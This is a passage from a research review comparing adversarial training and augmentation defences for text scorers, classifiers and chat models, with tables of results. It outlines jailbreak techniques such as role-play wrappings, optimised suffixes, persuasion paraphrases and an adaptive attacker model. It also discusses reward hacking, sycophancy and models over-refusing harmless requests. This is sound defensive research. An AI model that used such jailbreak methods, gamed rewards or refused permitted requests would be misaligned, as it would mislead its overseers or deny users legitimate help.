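$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s(p)}}{e^{s(p)}+\sum_{i=1}^{7}e^{s(n_i)}}$$

where $s(p)$ is the score of a relevant passage and $s(n_i)$ are the scores of seven irrelevant ones. The loss is small when the relevant passage scores well above the rest. Reward models train in the same way on one chosen and one rejected response.

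For noise, HotFlip and inserted sentences, the researchers made one small change to each training text and added a penalty:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\;s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

Here $x'$ is the altered text and $w$ sets the strength of the training. If a passage scores 2.0 and its altered version scores 2.3, the penalty is $0.09w$. If the altered version scores 1.7, the penalty is zero, because an attacker gains nothing by lowering the score. For inserted queries, the penalty applies when an irrelevant passage with the query inserted scores higher than the relevant passage.

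The paraphrase penalty, $w\,(s(x')-s(x))^2$, trains the model to give a text $x$ and its paraphrase $x'$ the same score. If the text scores 2, paraphrase scores of 1.7 and 2.3 incur the same penalty. PGD adds the ordinary loss a second time, calculated after one gradient step on the embeddings.

In this report, only training with HotFlip and PGD counts as adversarial training. The noise training doesn't seem to search for harmful edits, and the paraphrases and inserted sentences don't depend on the model's errors, so all three count as data augmentation.

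### How far the protection spread

The researchers trained each defence at low, medium and high strength. They then calculated a Spearman correlation between strength and robustness, with the undefended model as strength zero. The correlation is 1 if robustness rises at every step and close to 0 if there is no consistent trend. Each cell below gives the figures for the retriever, reranker and reward model, in that order. A positive number always means that stronger training made the model more robust. (The paper gives the insertion rows with the opposite sign.)

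| Attack | Noise training | HotFlip training | PGD | Insertion training | Paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.97 / 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.37 / 0.59 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.40 | 0.07 / −0.20 / 0.64 | 0.17 / −0.18 / 0.14 |
| HotFlip | 0.87 / 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.62 / 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.15 / −0.06 / 0.46 | 0.20 / −0.24 / 0.01 |
| Masked-model swaps | 0.68 / 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.39 / 0.27 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.23 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.20 / 0.00 / 0.09 |
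| Inserted sentence | 0.28 / −0.32 / 0.17 | 0.10 / −0.05 / 0.28 | 0.58 / 0.17 / −0.07 | 0.96 / 0.76 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.11 / 0.03 |
| Inserted query | 0.31 / −0.03 / – | 0.28 / 0.12 / – | 0.06 / −0.20 / – | 0.58 / 0.48 / – | 0.10 / 0.07 / – |

Noise training has a correlation of 0.87 with the retriever's robustness to HotFlip, but this measures how consistent the effect is, not how large. HotFlip still succeeded on every passage at every strength, though it needed an average of 24 edits at the highest strength instead of 16.

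The clearest failure is that protection doesn't carry over between edits and insertions. Sentence insertion succeeded against the undefended reranker 21.1% of the time, and still succeeded 20% to 23% of the time after medium-strength training on noise, HotFlip, PGD or paraphrases. Insertion training cut this to 0.2%, but left the reranker slightly easier to attack with noise or swapped words. With reward models, however, insertion training also made edits less effective, more so than PGD did. It isn't clear why.

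Masked-model swaps are the most useful test for comparing the defences because none of the models trained on them. The next table shows the average number of edits this attack needed after high-strength training, counting each failed attack as 512 edits.

| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 88 | 49 |
| Noise | 46 | 138 | 106 |
| HotFlip | 39 | 107 | 140 |
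| PGD | 41 | 102 | 67 |
| Insertion | 36 | 80 | 68 |
| Paraphrases | 36 | 78 | 54 |

Random noise beat HotFlip on two of the three models, although HotFlip also replaces tokens and so its training was more similar to the test changes. Searching for the model's weaknesses doesn't seem to have been essential here. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose each method's strength separately, according to the loss on unaltered development data, so "high strength" does not mean the same amount of training for each method.

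The number of successes is also hard to interpret, because an attack with hundreds of free word swaps can change what a passage is about. In one of the paper's examples, the passage about trees ended with sentences about coffee poisoning, so it was less obviously irrelevant to a question about caffeine.

### Combining the defences

The researchers also trained models on noise, HotFlip, PGD and insertions together. These models were generally the most robust, and on average they did their ordinary tasks about as well as the undefended models. Combined training is therefore a good choice for anyone who knows which attacks to expect. The results are weaker evidence about unexpected attacks, because the training covered four of the five test attacks. Against the fifth, masked-model swaps, it took 116 edits to fool the reranker with combined training and 115 to fool the one trained at the same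 strength on noise alone. The other two models gained slightly more from the combination.

Paraphrases had such weak and inconsistent effects that the researchers left them out of the combination. This shouldn't count heavily against paraphrasing in general, because the penalty only pulled two scores together, whereas SCPN's users added paraphrases as new labelled examples. None of the test attacks was a paraphrase, either, so the study didn't test whether the training helps against rewording.

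In another test, nobody specified the changes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chat model learns to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, but these responses may score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters trained against the combined reward models, another language model preferred its responses about 46% of the time and those from ordinary RLHF 39% to 43% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The advantage is small but statistically significant. Reward model accuracy doesn't fully explain it, because the reward model trained at high strength was barely more accurate than the undefended one but worked about as well as the one trained at medium strength.

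### Spam with unfamiliar characters

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured how far protection extends beyond the training attacks. They trained a BERT spam filter on messages altered by two attacks, one that inserts letters and one that inserts invisible characters, and compared it with a filter trained on all nine attacks in the study. The figures are the share of altered spam messages each filter caught.

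| Attack | No defence | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letters (in both training sets) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (in both training sets) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Spaces inside words | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Similar symbols, such as 0 for o | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
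| Replaced words | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |
| Reordered text | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

Salman and colleagues put five unseen attacks in the same class as inserted letters. On these, the filter trained on two attacks came within 2.3 points of the other filter. It fell 19.8 points short on look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а", which looks the same as a Latin "a" to a reader but is a different character to a computer. Salman and colleagues conclude that protection is "class-bounded", meaning it extends to similar attacks but much less to different ones.

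The figures support this less strongly than the two gaps suggest. The undefended filter already caught 94% to 97% of messages in the same-class attacks, which left little room for a large gap. It missed 58.7% of the messages with look-alike letters, and training on the two other attacks reduced that to 20.3%, removing about two thirds of the errors. The same training removed about two thirds of the errors for deleted letters and about two fifths for spaces inside words, so look-alike letters don't stand out by this measure. Salman and colleagues' "same class" also includes replaced words, which this report counts as a separate family.

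For someone running a spam filter, a 20% miss rate is still a serious problem. Salman and colleagues sent real messages between phones and found that look-alike letters and invisible characters arrived intact, but reordered text did not. They also combined BERT with two other types of classifier and marked a message as spam if any of them did. This further raised detection of spam with look-alike letters, to a rate the paper gives as 88.6% in one place and 91.4% in another, but it also caused more false alarms.

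The study tested the retrained filters on stored messages, which can flatter a defence, as they did with A2T.

### Training on several attacks at once

One way to prepare for an unknown attack is to train on many known ones. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, trained a classifier of offensive tweets on the output of five attacks and tested it with a sixth, which they call ToxicTrap. The attack's success rate fell from 72.2% to 6.1%. Against a classifier trained on ToxicTrap itself, the rate was higher, at 11.2%.

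This result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because ToxicTrap wasn't very new to the classifier. One of the five training attacks, adapted from TextBugger, inserts, deletes and swaps letters, uses look-alike characters and replaces words with their neighbours in an embedding space. ToxicTrap makes all of these changes too, but considers 20 neighbours per word instead of 5 and ranks the words slightly differently. The classifier trained on five attacks also saw more altered examples, which may explain why it did better than the one trained on ToxicTrap.

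The defence made the classifier worse on ordinary tweets, with the F1 score falling from 0.73 to 0.685 and the average recall across classes from 0.71 to 0.64. The attack success rate does not fully reflect this drop, because attacks start only from toxic tweets that the classifier recognises. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one example, ToxicTrap replaced a swear word before "arena tour" with "lousy", and classifying the new tweet as inoffensive may be correct.

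In their appendix, Bespalov and colleagues describe leaving out one attack at a time and training on the rest, which would be a better test, but they don't give separate results for each omitted attack. They also acknowledge a difficulty with this test, since a model not trained on TextFooler may still have trained on similar synonym swaps from another attack.

### A stronger search for the same kind of change

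An unseen attack can be hard to resist even if it only replaces words. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TEXTGRAD*, designed an attack that uses gradients to decide which tokens to replace and what to replace them with at the same time. It works roughly as follows:

1. Ask a masked language model for candidate replacements at each position.
2. Give each position a probability of being changed, and each candidate a probability of being chosen.
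3. Draw 20 altered texts according to these probabilities and calculate how the attack loss would change.
4. Adjust the probabilities along the gradient, keep them within the allowed limits, and repeat.
5. Draw final texts and keep the most fluent one that fools the classifier.

This attack succeeded on 93.5% of SST-2 sentences against ordinary BERT. Hou and colleagues then tried it on six versions of BERT, each trained with a published defence. Two of the defences use altered texts and four perturb embeddings. The attack succeeded at least 89% of the time against every version. On RTE, four of the six defended models were easier to attack than ordinary BERT, though RTE's small test set makes such differences unreliable.

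They also used TextGrad for adversarial training. These are the resulting accuracies on SST-2, on unaltered text and under four attacks:

| Training | Clean | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| PGD | 92.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| FreeLB | 93.5% | 7.3% | 26.2% | 14.7% | 18.8% |
| ASCC | 87.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 14.7% | 14.6% |
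| TextFooler | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| TextGrad | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |

Training on TextFooler gained 34 points against TextFooler but only 7 to 10 against the three attacks that take their words from a masked language model. Training on TextGrad, one of those three, gained more against attacks not used in training. It gained 18 points against TextFooler, which takes its synonyms from embeddings, and 15 to 29 against the other two masked-language-model attacks.

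It also lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points, more than most users would accept. Part of the loss may come from bad labels, a common problem when a masked language model supplies the words, although TextGrad removes antonyms listed in WordNet.

### Better accuracy without better robustness

Data augmentation often improves ordinary accuracy, but robustness may not improve with it. Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022) tested both in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*. They collected 41 ways of altering text and grouped them by their effect on the label. Some preserve the label, such as shortening "What is" to "What's". Others change it predictably. Turning "I love pizza" into "I hate pizza" reverses a sentiment label, and joining an article about surfing to one about machine learning gives a text that belongs partly to each topic.

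With ten original examples per class, the best label-preserving augmentation raised BERT's accuracy from 75.1% to 84.3% on AG News and from 64.7% to 76.2% on IMDB. But 11 of the 12 set-ups that improved robustness to existing attacks involved changes that alter the label, so label-preserving changes on their own accounted for at most one.

Deliberately changing the label avoids the assumption that the old label still fits, but it needs a new rule. Someone has to know that "hate" reverses the sentiment, or decide that the share of words from each article gives the right mixture of labels. Harel-Canada and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which mixes texts from whichever classes the model currently confuses most. This is no longer plain augmentation, because the model's errors influence the choice of training data.

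Adding more adversarial examples can also fail. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) trained a small model, ELECTRA-small, to find answers in a paragraph. The training data mixed ordinary questions from SQuAD with examples from AddSent, a dataset whose paragraphs contain an added distracting sentence. The model was scored by the percentage of its answers that matched exactly.

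| Share of AddSent examples | AddSent | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0 | 78.2 |
| 10% | 64.8 | 63.5 |
| 20% | 66.6 | 62.9 |
| 30% | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| 50% | 45.6 | 44.9 |

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh think the model overfitted to the patterns in AddSent. But if it had specialised in that attack, its AddSent score should have stayed high while its SQuAD score fell, and instead both collapsed. The researchers had only 1,779 AddSent examples to train on, so raising the share of AddSent in the training data may have meant using fewer ordinary questions and too little data overall.

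They then added four more kinds of distracting sentence to the training data, such as false dates and negated statements. At the best mixture, the AddSent score fell from 66.6 to 63.5, while at 50% it rose from 45.6 to 52.1. They didn't test the model on a kind of distraction it had not trained on, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the extra variety helps against new kinds.

A model about eight times larger reached 88.4 on AddSent and 90.0 on SQuAD, with no apparent trade-off between them. I would treat these scores with caution because one of the training mixtures contained 10,570 ordinary questions, exactly the size of the SQuAD development set used for testing. AddSent takes its questions from the same set, so the model may have trained on some of the answers. Larger models are also not always more robust. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring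 Models*, a reward model with 3 billion parameters was harder to fool by editing text than related models with 1 billion or 8 billion.

### Attacks that stop too early

A defence can appear to work because the tester stopped searching for successful attacks too soon. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* demonstrates this with noise attacks on the retriever. The attack uses beam search, which keeps several of the best altered texts at each step and tries further edits on each. The weaker version kept 8 texts, tried 8 variants of each and stopped after 128 steps. The stronger version kept 16 texts, tried 16 variants of each and stopped after 512 steps, so it could try up to 16 times as many texts.

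| Retriever | Success of weaker search | Success of stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| High-strength noise training | 9.3% | 78.0% |

Training appears to prevent almost nine in ten successful attacks when tested with the weaker search, but only about two in ten with the stronger one. Training had raised the average number of edits needed from 63 to 263, so a search that stopped at 128 usually ended before it could succeed. Making an attack four times as long is still useful, especially if a system limits how often anyone can query it, but it is not the same as making the attack fail.

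Limits on how much of the text may change have a similar effect. When Hou and colleagues let TextFooler change 5% of the words in SST-2 sentences, it succeeded against ordinary BERT 14.6% of the time. Its success rate rose to 42.7% at 10% of the words and 86.7% at 30%. Attack success rates therefore can't be used to compare a defence tested at 5% with one tested at 25%.

Testing with only one attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, even when that attack is usually strong. GBDA, an older gradient-based attack, succeeded on 85.7% of SST-2 sentences against ordinary BERT but only 27.7% against BERT trained with ASCC. TextGrad succeeded 92.0% of the time against the same ASCC-trained model.

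### Confidence that hides the way forward

Overconfidence can also make a classifier look robust, as Raina and colleagues showed by changing its temperature. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the correct label a raw score of 2 and the other label 0, so its confidence is 88%. If swapping a word lowers the first score to 1.5, confidence falls to 82%, and the attack can use this drop to identify a useful word.

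Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 0.05 makes them 40 before the swap and 30 after it. Both give a confidence so close to 100% that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 100%. The attack then has no change in confidence to use, although the swap brings the classifier just as close to an error as it did before the scores were divided.

ToxicTrap follows the classifier's output probabilities, and Bespalov and colleagues don't report adjusting the temperature before testing. Some of the fall from 72.2% to 6.1% could therefore come from overconfidence. TextGrad is much less exposed to this problem because its loss uses the raw scores:

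$$\max\big(Z_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i,\;0\big)$$

$Z_y$ is the raw score of the label the model originally predicted, and the other $Z_i$ are the raw scores of the remaining labels. Dividing them all by the same temperature changes the size of this loss but not which swaps reduce it. This may partly explain why FreeLB gained 10 points against TextFooler in Hou and colleagues' tests but only about one against TextGrad. TextGrad is also a stronger attack and draws its words from a different source, so the comparison can't show whether this explanation is right.

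Rescaling also does little to stop the edits used against rankers and reward models, because beam search keeps the texts with the highest scores and stretching the scores doesn't change their order.

### Results by grade of novelty

The table below compares each defence with an undefended model, using the experiments in this section and earlier ones. An empty cell means that none of these experiments tested that combination. The table omits the human attacks on which DI and ICE gained up to 11 points, because they don't fit any of the three grades.

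| Defence | Unseen search method | Unseen rule | Unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Large gain against prompt injection | Gain on SST-2, probably inflated; little on RTE | Gain against synonym swaps on IMDB; weak and inconsistent for scoring models |
| Random synonym swaps | Large gain on IMDB | Gains on AG News and IMDB with SAFER, which also averages predictions | |
| Random noise | Large gain for scoring models | | Gain against word swaps; none reliable against insertions |
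| Inserted text | | | Gain against edits for reward models only |
| Offline adversarial training | Moderate gain on IMDB | Large gain on toxic tweets, with mostly familiar edits; large gain against look-alike letters in spam | Little gain between synonym swaps and CAT-Gen's changes of product category |
| Online adversarial training on text | Large gain on IMDB | Gains on IMDB; almost none on MR or SNLI with A2T | Gain against noise with HotFlip training; none reliable against insertions |
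| Regions around listed synonyms | | Less than half the gain that the attacker's own list gave | |
| PGD and FreeLB on embeddings | | | Very uneven against word swaps; none reliable against insertions |

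## Does the comparison come out the same for large language models?

The comparison comes out only partly the same for large language models. As with BERT, attacking the current model during training protects it better than using attacks made in advance. But training with paraphrases and training with embedding shifts protect chat models against different kinds of jailbreak, so neither is clearly better. The adversarial methods also tend to make a model refuse many harmless requests.

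For a chat model, the label is the correct behaviour, which is to refuse a harmful request and answer anything else normally. The perturbation is a rewording of the request or text added to it, such as a role-play or a string of odd characters at the end. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Over-refusal is the counterpart of lost clean accuracy. A common test is XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process.

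### Answering the disguised request like the plain one

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train a model to respond to a wrapped prompt as it would to the plain one. For jailbreaks, their main method has three steps:

1. Wrap each harmful request in several jailbreaks.
2. Run the model on both versions, and keep the pairs where it refuses the plain request but complies with the wrapped one.
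3. Fine-tune the model to respond to the wrapped request with its own refusal of the plain one.

The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the plain request, $x'$ the wrapped one, and $\theta_0$ the model's parameters before this training. Nobody has to write the target responses, which would go out of date whenever the developer changed the rules on what to refuse.

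Between 830 and 1,330 pairs remained after the second step, depending on the model. The table gives percentages before and after training. The harmless prompts in WildJailbreak are worded like jailbreaks.

| Model | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 → 2.1 | 39.2 → 16.8 | 69.8 → 67.4 | 95.2 → 92.2 |
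| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 → 3.5 | 44.4 → 17.4 | 74.4 → 72.1 | 93.3 → 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 → 33.7 | 51.4 → 20.3 | 89.5 → 86.0 | 98.1 → 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 → 11.0 | 55.5 → 18.4 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 97.1 → 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 → 2.9 | 47.2 → 8.4 | 89.5 → 77.9 | 98.1 → 73.1 |

This is a large effect for about a thousand examples. It had little downside for the Gemma models, but Gemini's refusal rate on harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose from 2% to 27%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless look-alike prompts to the training data would fix this. They left such prompts out to compare methods in isolation.

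They also tried matching the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its responses. On Gemini this kept 95.2% of the WildJailbreak answers, but jailbreaks still succeeded on 52.2% of ClearHarm and 24.0% of WildguardTest.

The method depends on human design mainly for its wrappings. The researchers chose role-plays, text added before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests with the harmful one hidden among them. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people also have to supply the plain prompts and the filters. They tested wrappings from the training data together with new ones and didn't report the results separately, so it is unclear how much of the protection extends to new wrappings.

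They describe the wrapping as data augmentation, but under the definitions used here it is offline adversarial training with a very simple search, because the second step keeps only the wrappings that fooled the model. If a rewording makes a request harmless, the model is right to answer it, but the filter still keeps the pair, and training on it teaches the model a needless refusal. This is less likely with wrappings that leave the original request intact.

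The same method can be plain augmentation when nobody selects for errors. Irpan and colleagues also used it against sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion. They inserted wrong suggestions into multiple-choice questions and trained the model to answer as if the suggestions weren't there. Gemma 3 27B then avoided the suggested answer 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly. Using the model's own responses mattered here, because when they trained Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5 instead, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. For jailbreaks, responses from the previous generation of models sometimes worked better than fresh ones.

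### Fresh responses to fixed prompts

In consistency training of this kind, the model imitates responses that it wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have it learn from new responses at every step. The model in training reads the wrapped prompt and writes a response. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain prompt and gives a probability to each token of that response. Training then reduces the difference

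$$\delta_t = \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}) - \log P_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Suppose the model in training begins with "Sure" with probability 0.8, while the frozen copy, which sees the bare harmful request, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01. The difference is log 80, or about 4.4, and training makes that opening less likely. If "Sorry" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the difference is about −2.2 and training makes "Sorry" more likely.

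The prompts don't change during training. Han and colleagues used 100 harmful requests, each with one jailbreak, mostly taken from a published collection of role-play and scenario rewordings. Some of these jailbreaks failed against the undefended models, so a language model wrote replacements until more than 90% of the training requests had a jailbreak that worked. "On-policy" refers to the responses, so by the definitions used here this is still offline training on successful attacks.

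They compared on-policy training with ordinary consistency training on stored responses. Each cell gives percentages for the undefended model, training on stored responses, and on-policy training, in that order. The adaptive attack uses a second language model that learned to jailbreak each defended model. MATH-500 tests mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

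| Model | Success of stored jailbreaks | Success of adaptive attack | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 95 / 16.9 / 0.0 | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 | 84.3 / 45.3 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 / 4.1 / 0.0 | 100 / 12.0 / 1.2 | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 | 84.1 / 76.9 / 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2 / 0.0 / 1.1 | 94 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 | 74.1 / 10.2 / 62.1 |

The two defences looked equally good against stored jailbreaks and differed only under the adaptive attack. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the paper's text gives success rates of about 12% and 4% for the two Qwen models trained on stored responses, which are lower than the rates in its table.

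The perfect score of gpt-oss with stored responses probably means very little. Its mathematics score dropped from 90.6% to 6.8%, and a model that works this badly can't give a useful harmful answer either. Han and colleagues also say that it refused far more harmless requests than the on-policy version.

Stored responses may not be the main cause of this damage. The stored-response runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the on-policy runs, and Irpan and colleagues saw no comparable collapse after one pass through their data. On-policy training also lowered scores, by over 20 points on mathematics for Qwen3-8B and by 16 on following instructions for Qwen3-4B.

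To reduce sycophancy, Han and colleagues trained models on 14,222 pairs of questions with and without a wrong suggestion. The models adopted the wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after training on stored responses and 8.1% after on-policy training.

### A learned attacker still needs a judge

The adaptive attacker is a 7-billion-parameter language model that works without a list of permitted rewordings. It is given a harmful request, writes a jailbreak, receives the target's response and a score, and tries again for up to five rounds. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with its best score as the reward. In the test it had eight sessions per request, or up to 40 attempts, and the attack on a request counted as successful if any attempt worked.

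People still decide what counts as success. The score comes from another language model, which follows a written rubric called StrongREJECT:

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the target refused and 0 otherwise, and $c$ and $s$ rate how convincing and how specific the response is, from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 and 4 give 0.75, which just counts as a successful attack, while 4 and 3 give 0.625, which doesn't. Under the rubric, the judge must also ignore disclaimers and count unhelpfully vague responses as refusals. People also wrote the attacker's instructions, picked the harmful requests, and supplied an initial set of example jailbreaks.

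These choices matter more if the attacker supplies training prompts as well as test prompts. Han and colleagues trained the attacker only for testing, though an untrained version generated the replacement jailbreaks for the training set. An attacker trained on a judge's score will find prompts whose responses the judge overrates, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such judges already overstate attack success. The judge does help preserve labels, because it compares the response with the original harmful request. If a rewording makes the request harmless, a harmless answer should score poorly.

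### Shifting a chat model's embeddings

Searching for jailbreaks in text is slow, so Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the search to the embeddings. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a scripted harmful answer $\hat y$. Ten gradient steps, much like those of PGD, find a shift $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer as probable as possible. The shift to each token is limited to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. The model then minimises

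$$-\log P_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log P_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) - \log P_\theta(u \mid v)$$

averaged over the training data. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains on ordinary requests $v$ with good answers $u$, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The alternative was R2D2, an earlier method that appends strings of tokens to the request and optimises those strings during training. R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes through the model and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example, compared with 10 of each for embedding shifts. One update took 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with embedding shifts, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

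Training with shifted embeddings also protected the models against attacks in text. Every model the researchers trained became more robust on average against optimised strings, a genetic search for jailbreaks and a language model that rewrites the request. Fine-tuning one model in the same way but without the shifts brought no gain, which indicates that the improvement depended on the adversarial part of the training.

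The comparison with R2D2 is much less certain. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the rewriting attack succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against their own model, which was trained on embedding shifts. *MIXAT* (2025) tested the released versions of both and found the reverse, 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the embedding-shift model. Repeating the attack on the embedding-shift model gave 17.5% and then 5%. Both papers used only 40 requests, and the attack's results vary a lot by chance.

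This method removes the rules on permitted rewordings, but the choice of training requests still matters. Most were blunt commands, and the refusal was always the same sentence. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and that it also answered harmful requests when they were worded politely. They saw the same tendency in their own models. Such models have partly learned to refuse a style of sentence. Multiple-choice tests can hide this because they often leave out the formatting that puts a model in chat mode.

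### Paraphrases, shifts or both

*MIXAT* comes closest to this report's comparison, because the researchers trained the same chat models on paraphrases, on embedding shifts and on combinations of the two. Each paraphrase restates a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies that people defined in advance. The researchers chose the strategy at random, without looking at the model's errors, so training on the paraphrases alone is data augmentation.

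The MixAT method applies the embedding shifts to paraphrases in half the batches and to plain requests in the rest. A simpler variant alternates between unshifted paraphrases and shifted plain requests. The table shows attack success rates for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and the last row shows the share of XSTest requests the model answered.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrases | Shifts | Alternating | MixAT |
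|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 85.0% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Persuasive paraphrases | 87.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 97.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, with a branching search | 85.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Genetic search | 90.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised strings | 85.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
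| Jailbreaks written by people | 100.0% | 57.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Any of these | 100.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 15.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 98.8% | 94.0% | 45.6% | 47.2% | 74.0% |

Training on paraphrases protected best against other rewordings, including those of attackers that adapt to the model's responses, while training on embedding shifts protected best against optimised strings and jailbreaks written by people. An attacker who could try every attack still broke either model on about three quarters of the requests. Using both kinds of training reduced this to 22.5%, and applying the shifts to the paraphrases reduced it to 15%, though that is a difference of only three requests out of 40.

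The protection extended to attacks not used in training. The researchers later tested MixAT on 240 requests, leaving out the optimised strings because they take too long to generate. At least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of requests, compared with 56.2% for the released model trained on shifts alone.

The results were less clear for larger models. Each cell shows the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, followed by the share of XSTest requests answered.

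| Model | No defence | Paraphrases | Shifts | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0% / 98.0% | 70.0% / 84.4% | 82.5% / 48.4% | 25.0% / 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100.0% / 99.2% | 85.0% / 71.6% | 92.5% / 52.4% | 15.0% / 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0% / 98.8% | 100.0% / 92.0% | 82.5% / 42.0% | 7.5% / 47.2% |

MixAT resisted attacks far better than either of its parts alone, but all three of these models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. Training on paraphrases caused much less over-refusal, but it gave the largest model almost no protection, and the rewriting attack still succeeded on 92.5% of requests.

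The over-refusal may be partly avoidable. When the researchers applied every shift to a paraphrase, Zephyr answered 93.6% of the harmless requests, and at least one attack succeeded on only 12.5% of the harmful ones. But with 90% paraphrases it answered 53.6% of the harmless requests, and the rate ranged from 62.8% to 88.4% across three identical runs at the default setting, so the good result could be due to chance.

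Online training beat offline training, as Ivgi and Berant had found for synonym swaps in BERT. Generating all the adversarial examples against the original model raised the share of requests on which some attack succeeded from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3. The paraphrases don't depend on the model's errors, so the difference presumably comes from keeping the embedding shifts up to date.

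Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11, compared with $9 for paraphrases alone, $20 for shifts alone and $192 for R2D2. MixAT was cheaper than shifts alone only because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760. Adding a few optimised strings to the training data halved the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, to 7.5%, but raised the cost to $80.

The weak result for paraphrases on the 32-billion-parameter model is a reason not to assume that size helps. Howe and colleagues found no reliable benefit from size in classifiers without adversarial training. On IMDB, optimised strings fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the 12-billion-parameter one less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. After adversarial training, protection often carried over to a new type of attack better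 in larger models than in smaller ones. Among chat models with safety training, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models were also harder to jailbreak.

### Removing the scripted harmful answer

MixAT and its predecessor choose all their embedding shifts to push the model towards a harmful answer that someone supplied. Many methods of latent adversarial training do the same by shifting the activations in a middle layer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that training with a supplied answer prepares a model for one kind of failure, while real jailbreaks also lead to answers in character, in computer code or in other languages.

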